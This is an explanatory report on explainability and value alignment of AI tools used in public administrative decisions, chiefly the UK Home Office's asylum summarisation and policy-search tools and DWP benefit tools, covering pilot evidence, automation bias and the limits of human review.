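# Explainability and value alignment of AI systems in consequential public administrative decisions

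## Administrative decisions, the tools used in them, and what explanation and alignment mean

Public authorities use software, some of it artificial intelligence (AI), when they decide who receives a benefit, which families a social worker visits and who may stay in a country. Explainability is the degree to which people can find out how such software arrives at its output. Value alignment is the degree to which the priorities shown in a system's behaviour match the aims it is supposed to serve. Computer scientists apply both terms to all kinds of software, but the terms have a narrower meaning when the decision-maker is a public body, which may act only within its legal powers and has to answer for what it does. Asylum is a good running example because software can be used at almost every step of a claim.

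### One asylum file

Suppose a woman arrives in Europe without a passport and claims asylum. The examples below come from several countries, so a real claim might involve only a few of them.

At intake, the authority has to establish who she is and where she comes from. The Sussex Centre for Migration Research reports that, since 2018, Germany's federal migration office has run three programs as standard when an applicant has no valid passport or substitute. One recognises language and dialect, one transliterates Arabic names and indicates how common that spelling is in the claimed country of origin, and one analyses the data on devices such as phones. Her file may therefore contain a software assessment of her origins before anyone has interviewed her.

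The European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence in asylum procedures in the EU* (2025) mentions member states that use AI to match cases and transcribe speech. In *The Use of AI Tools in Asylum Procedures*, Liontou (2025), a caseworker for the Greek migration ministry, adds self-registration, remote interviews and forecasting to these uses. According to the EU's asylum agency, EUAA (2026), a German draft law of July 2026 would let officials who reasonably doubt details of an application check them automatically against publicly available data.

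The transcript of an asylum interview can run to 50 pages or more. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two British tools, one that summarises the transcript and one that searches and summarises the government's notes on conditions in the country of origin. Someone must then write the letter, and an article on the legal blog Verfassungsblog lists drafting official documents among the uses of such software. The article also reports that Austria's asylum authority already uses commercial AI products in its country research, including for translations and editing.

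Finally, the official decides and signs. The Home Office says its tools "do not, and cannot, replace any part of the decision-making process". *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing led by the campaign organisation Open Rights Group, objects that the tools write the text the official reads before deciding. Who is right depends partly on when the decision-making process begins.

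### What counts as a decision

An administrative decision is a decision by a public body, under legal powers, about a particular person's rights, benefits or duties. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which binds most Canadian federal departments, has a similar definition in its 2023 text (the government amended the directive in June 2025). Under that definition, an authorised official decides using powers from an Act of Parliament or the Crown, and the decision affects "legal rights, privileges or interests". The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives examples that include decisions on benefit applications, entry to the country and opening an investigation into someone's conduct, which counts as a decision even though nobody has yet imposed a penalty.

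The Canadian guide also covers the point in dispute over the British tools, although it has no force in Britain. Under the guide, a decision is partially automated, and the directive applies, whenever a system gives an officer an assessment, score, summary or other information in the course of making it. This is true even if a human makes the final decision, and it includes pilots whose outputs feed into real cases. By this standard, the interview summary is part of the decision process.

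A consequential decision is an administrative decision that seriously affects a person's income, care, liberty, family or right to stay in a country. The Canadian directive has four impact levels, ranging from brief and reversible effects to perpetual and irreversible ones, and departments have more duties at higher levels. A refused asylum claim belongs near the top of any such scale.

Discretion is an official's legal freedom to weigh circumstances and choose between lawful outcomes. If a regulation limits a programme to people aged 18 or over, software that checks dates of birth removes no discretion, and the Canadian guide leaves it out of scope. Software that sorts applications by complexity, using criteria it has worked out itself, is in scope because it replaces judgement. An official who uses such software keeps real discretion only with an override, meaning the legal and practical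 power to replace its output with their own judgement. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can make that power ineffective even though the official still formally holds it. Function creep, in which a tool approved for one use spreads to uses that affect people more, can do the same. The Canadian guide partly guards against function creep by requiring departments to treat an existing system as new when they use it for a different service or group of clients.

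Officials exercise their discretion to serve a public aim, which is what the statute and the lawful policy under it exist to achieve, including limits such as equal treatment. In asylum law, the aim is roughly to protect people who would face persecution and to refuse those who would not, by a fair procedure. The tools that assist officials have to serve the same aim.

### Three kinds of tool

Much of the confusion in this field arises because "AI" refers to very different kinds of systems. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) divides the systems in government into five classes according to what each lets officials, citizens and auditors do. For most purposes, it is enough to distinguish three kinds of tools, though the middle kind includes both readable and unreadable ones.

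A rules-based tool applies rules that people wrote. It takes facts about a person as entries in fixed fields (age, income, months of residence), runs them through conditions and tables, and produces an eligibility result, an amount or a total of points. Identical entries always give identical results. Rystrøm and colleagues name the benefits platforms of Florida, Texas and California as examples, and note that their failures typically came from rules that programmers had coded wrongly, or from policy that was distorted when it was turned into software. Such tools also shift discretion from caseworkers, who made choices for individual applicants, to whoever makes those choices once, in code, for every applicant.

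A scoring model is a statistical model, trained on past cases, that gives each new case a number, such as a risk of error or fraud. Its developers start from records in which the outcome is already known and let a fitting procedure work out how much weight each recorded characteristic should carry. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a model of this kind to score families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. Its method is logistic regression, which can be written in two lines:

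z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Each x is a fact about the case, each b is a weight learned from the old records, and p is the estimated probability of the outcome. In an invented example, the starting value b₀ is −3 and each earlier report about a family has a weight of 0.8. Two earlier reports give z = −1.4 and a probability of about 20%, and a third report raises the probability to about 35%. Anyone with the weights can redo this calculation and see what changed the score. Other scoring models, such as deep neural networks and random forests (which combine the results of many decision trees), use so many interacting steps that even experts cannot usefully follow them. Rystrøm and colleagues call models that people can follow glass-box and these others black-box.

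A language model takes in text and gives out text. An official, or a program acting for one, supplies a prompt, which usually contains an instruction and a document such as an interview transcript. The model breaks the text into fragments called tokens, computes a probability for every token that could come next, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is thus a long product:

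P(answer) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × P(t₃ | prompt, t₁, t₂) × …

No step in this procedure compares the finished summary with the transcript. The immigration-law site EIN quotes a legal opinion that relies on the same feature of the two British tools, which is that they create new text for the official to consider, whereas an index or an ordinary search would point to existing text. Developers increasingly connect language models to databases and other software so they can carry out sequences of actions. Rystrøm and colleagues treat these agentic systems as a separate class because overseeing them requires monitoring a process as it runs as well as judging a single output.

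### Where opacity comes from

People call all three kinds of tool "black boxes", but for very different reasons. Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by a company or state, people's lack of technical knowledge, and the way machine-learning algorithms work at the scale where they are useful.

An authority can keep any tool secret, whether it is a one-page points table or a neural network. In the British asylum case, Alsherif and Deen report that the Home Office has refused to release the prompt for its summary tool, and that neither tool appears in the government's public register of algorithms. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, the responsible minister, Norris (2026), confirmed that the ministry gives claimants no details of its processes or tools, and added that this was already so before AI. Publishing the information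 would end this kind of secrecy. With language models, the authority itself may also lack information, because an outside company usually trained the model and holds the details of its data and design. The Canadian directive addresses commercial secrecy by requiring departments that license proprietary software to keep the right to access it, test it and let outside reviewers audit it.

Lack of expertise matters most when a tool's workings can be written out and read. This is true of the rules in a rules-based tool and the weights in a simple scoring model, but a claimant, her lawyer and quite possibly the official who signs the decision cannot understand them without help, so publication alone does nothing for them. Training and independent expert reviews with plain-language summaries help. The Canadian directive requires peer review for systems above the lowest of its four impact levels,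 and training courses for staff from the third level up.

Complexity is the hardest source of opacity to remove, because it remains even after full disclosure to a fully qualified reader. It mainly affects black-box scoring models and language models. Even if an authority published every number inside a large neural network, a specialist could not learn from them why one claimant's summary left out an arrest. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that thousands of intersecting hand-written rules, or a regression with thousands of variables, can also be too complex for a human mind to hold. A national benefits system may well be opaque in this way even though people wrote every line of it.

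### Explanations and reasons

A claimant's lawyer who demands "an explanation" may want any of four things, and an authority can supply one while withholding the rest.

The least of them is the fact that a tool exists and played a part in the case. The Canadian directive treats this as notice, which departments give before the decision at every impact level except the lowest. The next is a general account of what data the tool uses, what it computes and how officials use the result. For lower-impact decisions, Canadian departments need only publish such an account covering common results. A claimant given a general account of the asylum summary tool would learn that a language model had condensed her interview, but not what it had left out.

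For that she needs an explanation of one output, her own summary. An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that actually produced the output, rather than factors that merely sound plausible. The distinction matters most with language models. When asked, a language model can justify its answer in a fluent paragraph, but Rystrøm and colleagues warn that nothing guarantees that the paragraph reflects how the model produced the answer.

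Reasons are the statement of facts, law and reasoning that a public body gives for a decision so that people can understand and challenge it. In the asylum file, they would set out which parts of the woman's account the official believed, what the evidence about her country shows and how the legal test for refugee status applies to those findings. The official has a duty to give these reasons, and no property of the software can fulfil it. The Canadian directive distinguishes explanations from legally required reasons, since it requires explanations of automated decisions "in addition to any applicable legal requirement".

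Either can be sound while the other fails. "Three earlier reports raised the score" may be a faithful explanation, but it is not a lawful reason for removing a child unless the statute makes earlier reports relevant and sufficient. Conversely, a refusal letter may be well reasoned on every fact it mentions and still rest on a summary that omitted the decisive one. The claimant could not tell this from the letter, because its author never saw the missing fact.

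Authorities also choose how much of this to disclose and to whom. *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, describes the most common mistake in the debate as assuming that an authority must reveal either its source code or nothing, and recommends giving different audiences different information. The British search tool is an example of disclosure that reaches only one audience. In another answer, also titled *Asylum*, Norris (2026) stated that the ministry logs every question officials put to the tool and that the logs are auditable. An auditor could use these logs, but a claimant who does not know that the tool exists cannot ask for them.

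### Whose values

For a public body, value alignment is the degree to which the priorities shown in an AI system's behaviour match the purpose for which parliament gave the body its powers. Outside government, alignment usually means that a system does what its user wants, within limits set by its developer. In public administration, neither has the final say, and their aims can differ from parliament's. The official using the system may want short summaries and fewer open files, while the vendor wants a product that does well on general tests and sells to many customers. The definition does not assume that software holds values. If a summary tool regularly keeps dates and places but drops accounts of ill-treatment, it gives priority to dates and places in practice, whatever anyone intended.

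New York City's MyCity chatbot shows what can happen when an authority relies on the vendor's standard without checking it. The city built the chatbot on outside models to guide business owners through local regulation and, according to Rystrøm and colleagues, launched it without enough testing on that subject. The chatbot told employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips, an answer that was in a sense helpful to the user but contradicted the law it was supposed to explain.

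Public aims are seldom as clear as the law on tips. A statute may require speed, accuracy and equal treatment without ranking them, and leave the balance to discretion. Policy changes with governments, so a tool that fitted the rules last year may not fit them now. Because the definition includes the word "lawful", a tool that faithfully carries out a minister's unlawful instruction is not aligned. Few aims can be measured directly, so developers have to pick a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the aim. The tool follows the proxy even where it differs from the aim.

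None of this depends on whether anyone can understand how the tool works. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that denies a benefit to anyone out of work for more than six consecutive months. The rule is easy to understand, but it may still disadvantage women who have taken maternity leave, and so breach the equal treatment that forms part of the public aim. That fault is easy to find because the rule is readable.

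Making a model more readable can make it treat people less equally. Rystrøm and colleagues argue that simple models, because they have few parts, tend to fit the majority and do worse on minorities and unusual cases. They call the tension between flexibility and interpretability a technical inevitability. That seems too strong as a general rule, since a short model loses little accuracy where a few facts carry most of the information. Where the tension does exist, an authority may have to choose between a tool it can read and one that treats people more equally.

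An unreadable model can also be wrong. Amazon scrapped a hiring model, trained on ten years of résumés, that marked down applications mentioning women's colleges or women's sports, and no single line in it contained the bias. Another unreadable model might sort asylum claims just as the statute intends, but the authority that owned it could not confirm this by inspecting the model. It would have to compare outcomes with the law across many cases, as the Canadian directive requires departments to do on a regular schedule, and it would learn only about the kinds of cases it tested.

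## How a tool for routine tasks comes to shape consequential decisions

Public bodies mostly introduce AI to save time on office work such as summarising, sorting and coding. *AI and Government Workers* (Shorey, 2025), a review of US state and local government, traces much of the demand to unfilled posts. In Britain, the pressure on asylum officials comes from the backlog, which stood at 90,686 cases at the end of 2024, according to Context's *AI will help make 'life-or-death' calls in rammed UK asylum system*. A tool introduced to save time can change the outcome of a case, even though nobody approved it for that purpose.

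### A summary becomes what the official reads

The two British asylum tools, Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) for interview transcripts and Asylum Policy Search (APS) for country notes, are the best-documented example. The Home Office piloted each tool in two decision-making units, which it chose because they were available, and compared officials who had the tool with those who did not.

| | ACS | APS |
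|---|---|---|
| Pilot period (2024) | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Officials with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Officials without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

A summary saved officials 23 minutes, or 32% of the time they spent reviewing a transcript. This implies that a review took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. APS saved officials about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 while writing the decision.

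Technical specialists read every ACS summary before any official used it, and they withdrew 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. Officials then handled those cases in the usual way. Of the users who worked with the remaining summaries, 23% were not fully confident in them. That figure seems to come from a survey that 26 people answered, in which case it represents six people. Only 42% of respondents thought the summary gave them the right amount of information. (Context reported this as the share who found the information correct, which is a different complaint.)

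The summaries also lacked references to the transcript, so an official who doubted a sentence had to search the whole transcript for its source. The designers had left references out to keep the pilot technically simple, and some officials said they saved little time as a result. The Home Office reported this fault in ACS, although Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) attributes it to APS. APS users said that 82% of their queries returned enough information and references.

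Nobody has published what was wrong with the 9%. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) notes that the faults could be invented facts, omissions or misreadings. The type of fault matters because an official who conducted the interview might spot an invented arrest but could easily miss that a real one was left out.

To find out whether the tools affected the decisions themselves, reviewers checked a sample of them in Calibre, the department's quality-assurance system. Similar proportions passed in both groups, and the Home Office concluded that neither tool had made decisions better or worse.

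### Whether the pilots could have found an effect

The pilots were too small to support that conclusion. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects a difference of a given size if the difference is real, and researchers usually aim for 80%. For two groups of n₁ and n₂ cases, the smallest difference that meets this standard is roughly:

d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The base rate p is the share of decisions that would pass without the tool. A base rate of 50% is realistic. Britain's independent borders inspector reports in *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) that 51% of routinely sampled decisions were satisfactory in the year to March 2025 and 54% in the year to October 2025.

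With 334 and 95 cases, the ACS pilot was likely to detect a decline in the share of satisfactory decisions only if the share fell from 50% to about 34% or lower, a drop of about 16 percentage points. For APS, the threshold is about 13 points.

Even these figures are generous, because they assume that reviewers checked every logged case. The Home Office says they took a "dip-sample" but does not give its size. If they had checked one case in five, the ACS comparison would have rested on about 67 decisions against 19, and the threshold would be 36 points. Several cases also came from the same official, and such cases tend to be similar, so they provide less information than the same number of independent ones. The threshold could be lower, however, depending on what the Home Office means by "sustained" decisions, which it does not define. If it means decisions with the right outcome, whatever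 their other faults, the base rate would be about 93%, and the formula would give a threshold of about 8 points for the full set of cases.

The null result establishes little, given the 9% error rate. If officials had used every faulty summary, and each had turned a sound decision into an unsound one, the share of sound decisions would have fallen by at most 9 points. The pilot would probably have missed a drop of that size at a base rate of 50%. In fact, the specialists had removed those summaries before anyone could rely on them, so the pilot tested ACS together with a full specialist check. It could detect only a very large effect of the two combined, so it could not have detected a moderate improvement either.

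The Home Office acknowledged that the pilots were small, the units were not representative and its methods relied on self-reporting. It recommended a full evaluation after deployment.

### After the rollout

Tuckett reports that APS was in place across all decision-making units by July 2025. Published launch dates for ACS differ, mainly because its planned launch was delayed. Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire* and Open Rights Group's January 2026 paper both give January 2026, but they were describing a plan. The minister, Norris, told Parliament on 13 April 2026 that ACS would launch that month. On 20 April he said it was not yet in operation, and on 28 April he said it had started the day before. Six officials had told the inspector in the summer of 2025 that they had used ACS, presumably during the pilots.

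An MP asked what would stop inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. In his answer of 28 April, Norris cited the rule that officials must read all the evidence, and the quality checks on interviews and decisions. He mentioned no check on summaries before caseworkers use them. He said the department was still setting out its evaluation and feedback arrangements for ACS, which was already live.

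Specialists still check some summaries, but very few. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (2026) puts the share at 0.3% of summaries generated between April and July. Illingworth's *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026) gives the underlying counts from freedom-of-information disclosures. Specialists checked 203 summaries, passed 139 and failed 45. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced, so Illingworth estimates about 70,000, from an average of 17,515 cases a month over four months. But ACS started only on 27 April, so the total to the end of July may be nearer 55,000 and the share nearer 0.4%. On either estimate, officials received more than 99% of summaries without a specialist having read them.

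Of the 203 summaries checked, 45 (22%) failed, compared with 9% in the pilot. If the 203 were a random sample, the true rate would lie between about 17% and 28%, so chance alone would not explain the increase. But the Home Office has not published how it chose them, and it has changed the test. In the pilot, missing information was enough to remove a summary. Under the current marking form, a summary fails if specialists judge it not useful for getting to know the case or give it a low score for factual consistency. They also score whether it leaves out the most important facts, but a summary cannot fail because of a low score for this. The current test is therefore more lenient about omissions, which are the errors officials are least able to notice.

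Officials can report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. If the 22% failure rate held across 55,000 summaries, about 12,000 would have been defective. Illingworth cautions that people always under-report through voluntary channels, so the seven reports are weak evidence of the summaries' quality. They do suggest that the department cannot rely on caseworkers' reports to find the faults.

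The Home Office also reported that it had completed equality impact assessments for both tools and that they showed it was complying with its legal duty, but Alsherif and Deen found that it had published neither assessment. The pilot provides little evidence on whether outcomes differed between groups of claimants, because the numbers were too small for a full test. For ACS, the Home Office reported a comparison only for the most common nationality.

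### An aid that cannot decide

The department's claim that the tools are only an aid depends on two rules. Officials must read all the evidence, and those who use APS must also open the full country note. Officials who follow these rules should find any fact the summary left out when they read the transcript.

Open Rights Group objects that the tools select what the official sees, and this can be true even when officials follow both rules. Suppose a claimant describes a family dispute at length and mentions a brief detention on page 31. An official who has just read a summary about a family dispute will already have a theory of the case when they reach page 31. Alsherif and Deen add that no rule requires caseworkers to check the output against its source. Officials can meet their duty to read all the evidence without comparing the transcript with the summary line by line.

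Illingworth points out that the 23 minutes saved were minutes of transcript review, and concludes that the saving exists only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. That goes a little too far, because people read a long document faster when they already know its outline, and pilot users described the summary as a refresher. In the inspector's survey, 73% of officials said they always or often work on the "interview-decide" model, in which the interviewer also decides the claim, so for them the summary may be a refresher. But 882 decision makers left between April 2024 and May 2025, an annual rate of 42%, and an official who inherits a departed colleague's case may learn about it from the summary first. A study that recorded which pages officials opened, and for how long, could settle much of this, but the pilots relied on officials' own logs.

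The Home Office's AI asylum tools may face an outside review. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) relays that the borders inspector has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing next year's inspections. The inspectorate would not confirm what it will inspect. The Home Office has promised to publish updated evaluations.

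### A sorting step decides whose case gets attention

A sorting tool affects people by changing when they get attention or how much they get. A mild example is a tool at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most British benefits, that flags messages from Universal Credit claimants as possibly urgent. Case managers used to flag these by hand, which took more than 24 hours. The tool helps claimants whose messages it flags, but someone who describes an emergency in unusual words may wait behind them, even though no official has decided that this person's case matters less.

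The stakes are higher when the tool sorts people for investigation. The Independent's *DWP reveals how it is using AI to make decisions on benefits* reports that an internal assessment of a DWP fraud-detection model found a "statistically significant outcome disparity", with bias by age, disability and nationality among other factors. UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*, relaying a Guardian article, describes Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, a system the Home Office uses to prioritise and assess cases. The Home Office had scrapped an earlier tool, which gave risk scores to visa applicants from certain countries, after a legal challenge in 2020.

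Sorting can also distort the records an authority later relies on. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 claimants, and 5% of claims in each group contain an error. If a tool sends 400 people from the first group and 100 from the second to investigators, and selects no better than chance within each group, the investigators will find about 20 errors in the first group and 5 in the second. The files then show four times as many errors in the first group, even though both groups have the same error rate, and the authority may train its next model on those files.

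Western (2025), in *Social Security Benefits*, a written answer to Parliament, stated that DWP does not use AI "to replace human judgement to determine or deny a payment". Such a statement can be accurate and still omit something that matters to claimants. If a model selects them for investigation, they may face questions and delay well before any official exercises that judgement.

### A clerical code fixes how a claim is handled

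Another DWP tool outputs only a code. People who claim Employment and Support Allowance, a benefit for those whose illness or disability limits their work, type their condition into a free-text box. The tool finds the closest entry in the department's list of recognised conditions, and other software automatically registers the claim under it. An agent reviews the case and decides on the award only after the claim is registered.

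The first version, which started in July 2020, matched conditions by comparing spellings. It got only 35% right, and agents had to correct the rest by hand. According to UKAuthority's slides about the tool, *Improving an existing solution with a Large Language Model*, the software mapped "complex PTSD" to coma and a torn rotator cuff to termination of pregnancy.

In 2024 the developers replaced the spelling comparison with a model that represents meaning. DWP calls it a large language model, but it is a small model that generates no text. It converts a phrase into a list of 384 numbers, called an embedding, so that phrases with similar meanings get similar lists. The software then picks the entry closest to the claimant's phrase. The usual measure of closeness between a phrase v and an entry u is the cosine of the angle between them:

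similarity(v, u) = (v · u) / (|v| |u|)

Such a tool can only select a condition from the list, so it cannot produce one that isn't there. But some entry is always the closest match, even when none fits, and DWP's public record mentions no minimum score below which an agent makes the choice instead.

The new version matched 87% of 360 test cases correctly, which puts the true rate between about 83% and 91%. DWP also reports a later monthly average of 91.4%, but does not explain who decides whether a match is correct. If a match counts as correct whenever agents leave it unchanged, the figure includes the errors they miss. The developers had planned to check a sample of live claims after launch, but in February 2025 they had still not done so because, according to DWP, operational staff "seem to be content with the current accuracy".

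The definition of a correct match can itself affect claimants. DWP cites as a success that the new model maps "chronic fatigue" to "fatigue", because it treats "fatigue" as the key to the condition and "chronic" as unimportant. But the benefit depends on how far a condition limits someone's work, so whether it is chronic could matter a great deal. The agent can still recover this detail by reading the claimant's own words, but will miss it if they rely on the match alone.

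By early 2025 the tool had processed more than 780,000 cases, about 14,000 a month, and had saved roughly three minutes on each. At 91.4% accuracy, about 1,200 claims a month would start under the wrong condition. As a safeguard, DWP requires agents to check the code as one of their on-screen tasks and has trained them not to simply accept the result. Because of automation bias, agents probably found it easier to question the matches when two in three were wrong than they do now that most are right. DWP does not explain in its record what happens to a claim if an agent misses a wrong code, so outsiders cannot tell how serious the remaining errors are.

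According to the Independent, DWP first disclosed the tool in February 2025, more than four years after it came into use. It was the first DWP system on the government's public register of algorithms, although departments had been required for a year to register such tools.

### A tool turns up in other work

DWP says it uses medical matching only for this one benefit. A tool with a narrow task is fairly easy to restrict in this way, but a general-purpose assistant is much harder because staff can use the same chat window to draft an email or a refusal letter.

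The Home Office had given staff Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, but did not permit its use in asylum interviews or decisions. Tuckett's inspectors nevertheless found evidence that officials had used Copilot and ChatGPT in both interviews and decision letters. Managers said they had dealt with these instances. In the inspectors' July 2025 survey, 38 of 252 officials (15%) said they had used AI tools other than ACS and APS for interviews or decisions, while 95 (38%) said they had used APS. The survey does not establish how many of the 38 broke the rules, but it shows that more than one or two people used AI tools unofficially. Managers also said Copilot's arrival had made staff less aware of APS, the tool they were allowed to use.

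Copilot has also reached the appeal stage, this time with permission. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that immigration judges may use a restricted version to outline cases, summarise bundles of evidence and list disputed issues. They may not use it for analysis and remain solely responsible for their judgments, but they may ask it whether a draft decision has overlooked anything in the evidence. One language model could therefore summarise a claimant's interview for the first decision, and another could summarise her evidence for the appeal. If both models tend to omit the same kind of detail, the appeal is a weaker check on the first decision than it appears.

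### The model changes behind the tool

An authority can also keep a tool's name, screen and purpose while replacing its underlying method. When DWP changed its matching method in 2024, it treated this as a change request for a live system, reasoning that only the technical approach was different. It updated its data protection assessment and carried out an equality assessment. But the change altered who was at risk of a wrong code. The old software confused conditions with similar spellings, whereas the new model is more likely to confuse conditions with related meanings, and those errors look more plausible to an agent.

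Outsiders cannot establish which model the asylum tools use. Computing and WIRED name OpenAI's GPT-4, while Open Rights Group's later publications name the company's newer GPT-4o. Illingworth notes that no published government document names either. The Home Office says that ACS does not learn or change through use. Open Rights Group responds that Microsoft, whose cloud service hosts the model, regularly updates and replaces versions, so the tool's behaviour could change anyway, but it does not show that this has happened to ACS. About 18 months passed between the last phase of the pilot and the launch, and if the model or the prompt changed in that time, the 9% error rate and the 23-minute figure describe a different system. The department could check whether the tool's behaviour has changed by running the same transcripts through it after every update to the model or prompt and comparing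 the summaries.

### Targets that assume the tool is in use

An official can ignore an optional tool only if her workload leaves her time to do so. Together, the savings in the two pilots come to an hour per case, though this is only an illustration because no unit tested both tools at once. An official with five cases a week would gain five hours. She can spend some of that time checking the summaries against the transcripts if her target stays the same, but if her managers add a sixth case, it takes up those hours and she must continue relying on the tools to keep up.

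The British government announced its asylum tools together with new time targets, according to Context. EIN's *Home Office expand AI use asylum decision making after promising pilot results* reports that the Home Office published its evaluation on the same day it proposed a 24-week limit for certain asylum appeals, which were taking nearly 50 weeks on average. In July 2025, by which time APS had reached every unit, the Home Office raised productivity targets for asylum officials. Tuckett does not link the increase to the tools and notes that a time-and-motion study later supported it, so the timing may be a coincidence.

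Officials were in any case working under conditions that could lead them to depend on the summaries. No core unit was meeting its quality target when the productivity targets went up. In the inspector's survey, 86% of officials disagreed that their targets were at the right level, and 84% believed that senior managers put quantity first. The ACS pilots ran in 2024, before the increase, so they could not test how closely officials would check a summary under the higher targets.

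Returning to the old way of working is even harder once an authority has replaced its experienced staff. Shorey recounts how Indiana modernised applications for health cover and food assistance, using online forms and a call centre in place of interviews with career caseworkers. New employees lacked the experience to assess the questions they faced and could not keep millions of pages indexed. Denials rose by 50%. The remaining state employees had to correct the mistakes, and many burned out and left.

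## What the official who signs the decision can catch

When people object to a tool, authorities usually point to the official who signs the decision. The Home Office does this for its asylum summaries and DWP for its medical codes. That official is a safeguard only if they notice wrong outputs reasonably often and can do something about them.

### What a reviewer needs

To correct a tool's output, an official needs the material the tool worked from, time to read it, the expertise to see that something is wrong, the authority to replace the output, and confidence that using this authority will not count against them. Lacking any one of these may make the other four useless. For example, an expert with full authority and enough time still cannot restore a fact that a summary left out if they never see the transcript.

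Officials may formally have access to the source material but lack it in practice. A fraud score may arrive without the records it was based on, and the asylum summaries lacked references to the transcript. Officials also lose time to check the output when managers raise targets because the tool saves time.

Officials' expertise tends to erode gradually, because they learn to judge cases by judging them. A caseworker who corrects drafts from an AI tool mostly practises correcting drafts, and gets less practice at judging cases than one who reads the transcripts and forms her own view. Recruits who have always had the tool may never acquire the skill they need to check it. An authority can also lose the skill all at once, as Indiana did when it replaced career caseworkers with a call centre.

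This loss of skill can make a pilot look better than the service that follows, because the officials in the pilot learned the job without the tool. British asylum decision makers were leaving at a rate of 42% a year. At that rate, if everyone were equally likely to leave, only about one in five pilot participants would still be there three years later (0.58³ ≈ 0.20).

The law may deny an official the authority to override a tool, as in the Australian case below, or procedure may make that authority too awkward to use. An official who needs a supervisor's approval to depart from a score, but not to follow it, will probably override only when she is fairly sure the score is wrong. Managers can also discourage overrides without openly punishing them, because an official who follows the tool can point to its recommendation if the decision turns out badly, while one who overrides it takes the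 blame alone.

### How officials respond to wrong scores

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested for automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants made hypothetical staffing decisions about schoolteachers. Each participant saw a prediction about a teacher, from either an algorithm or a human expert, and other information that contradicted it. If people defer to machines in particular, they should follow the algorithm's prediction more often than the expert's. Participants did not do this in the first experiment (605 participants), the second (904) or the third (1,345 civil servants).

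The result is only partly reassuring, because the experiments compared deference to a machine with deference to a person, and participants may have checked neither carefully enough. An official also has most reason to stop checking on the hundredth case of the month, with a tool that has been right 90 times, and a one-off decision in a survey does not reproduce those conditions.

The second experiment also tested for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about the person's group. Participants showed this tendency whether the advice came from the algorithm or the expert, but the civil servants in the third experiment did not. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the civil servants were more alert to bias because of a recent Dutch scandal over childcare benefits, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. If so, this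 alertness might fade as they forget the scandal.

Through selective adherence, review can create unequal treatment even when the tool treats groups alike. Suppose a tool makes 50 harmful errors in each of two equally sized groups. If reviewers catch half of the errors in the first group but only 30% in the second, because the wrong outputs for the second group seem plausible to them, 25 errors remain in the first group and 35 in the second.

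The best evidence that officials can resist a faulty tool comes from the child welfare model in Allegheny County. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied the staff who screen calls to the county's child maltreatment hotline and decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault had made the software display some wrong scores. The researchers worked out the correct scores and compared how screeners responded to right and wrong ones. Screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

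The finding is based on real decisions by experienced staff, so it is more informative than a survey about hypothetical teachers. But a score counted as wrong if it differed from what the model would have produced without the fault. The study does not show that screeners could spot errors in the model itself, such as a weight that overstates the risk for every family of a certain kind. Screeners who see that error every day may come to think of it as normal.

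The screeners also knew what the caller had reported, so they could check a score against that information. An official who learns about a case from a language model's summary may have nothing to compare it with, so results about scores may overstate how well officials can check summaries.

### How much a review can add

Reviewers can also introduce errors by overturning correct outputs. Suppose a tool errs in 5% of cases, and reviewers catch 40% of the errors but wrongly overturn 2% of the correct outputs. In 1,000 cases, the tool makes 50 errors, of which reviewers correct 20 and miss 30. They also wrongly overturn 19 of the 950 correct outputs, which leaves 49 wrong decisions. Review has therefore reduced the error rate only from 5% to 4.9%.

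In general, if e is the tool's error rate, c the share of errors that reviewers catch and w the share of correct outputs that they wrongly overturn, then:

final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Review reduces errors only if e × c is greater than (1 − e) × w, where e is the system's error rate, c is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch, and w is the share of correct outputs that they overturn. With a 5% error rate, there are 19 correct outputs for every wrong one, so reviewers have to be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a correct one. If they overturn 2% of correct outputs, they must catch more than 38% of the errors.

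The same reviewers would be much more useful with a worse tool. If the tool erred in 20% of cases, they would reduce the error rate to 13.6%. An authority that improves its tool may therefore find that human review no longer helps, even though the reviewers are as good as before.

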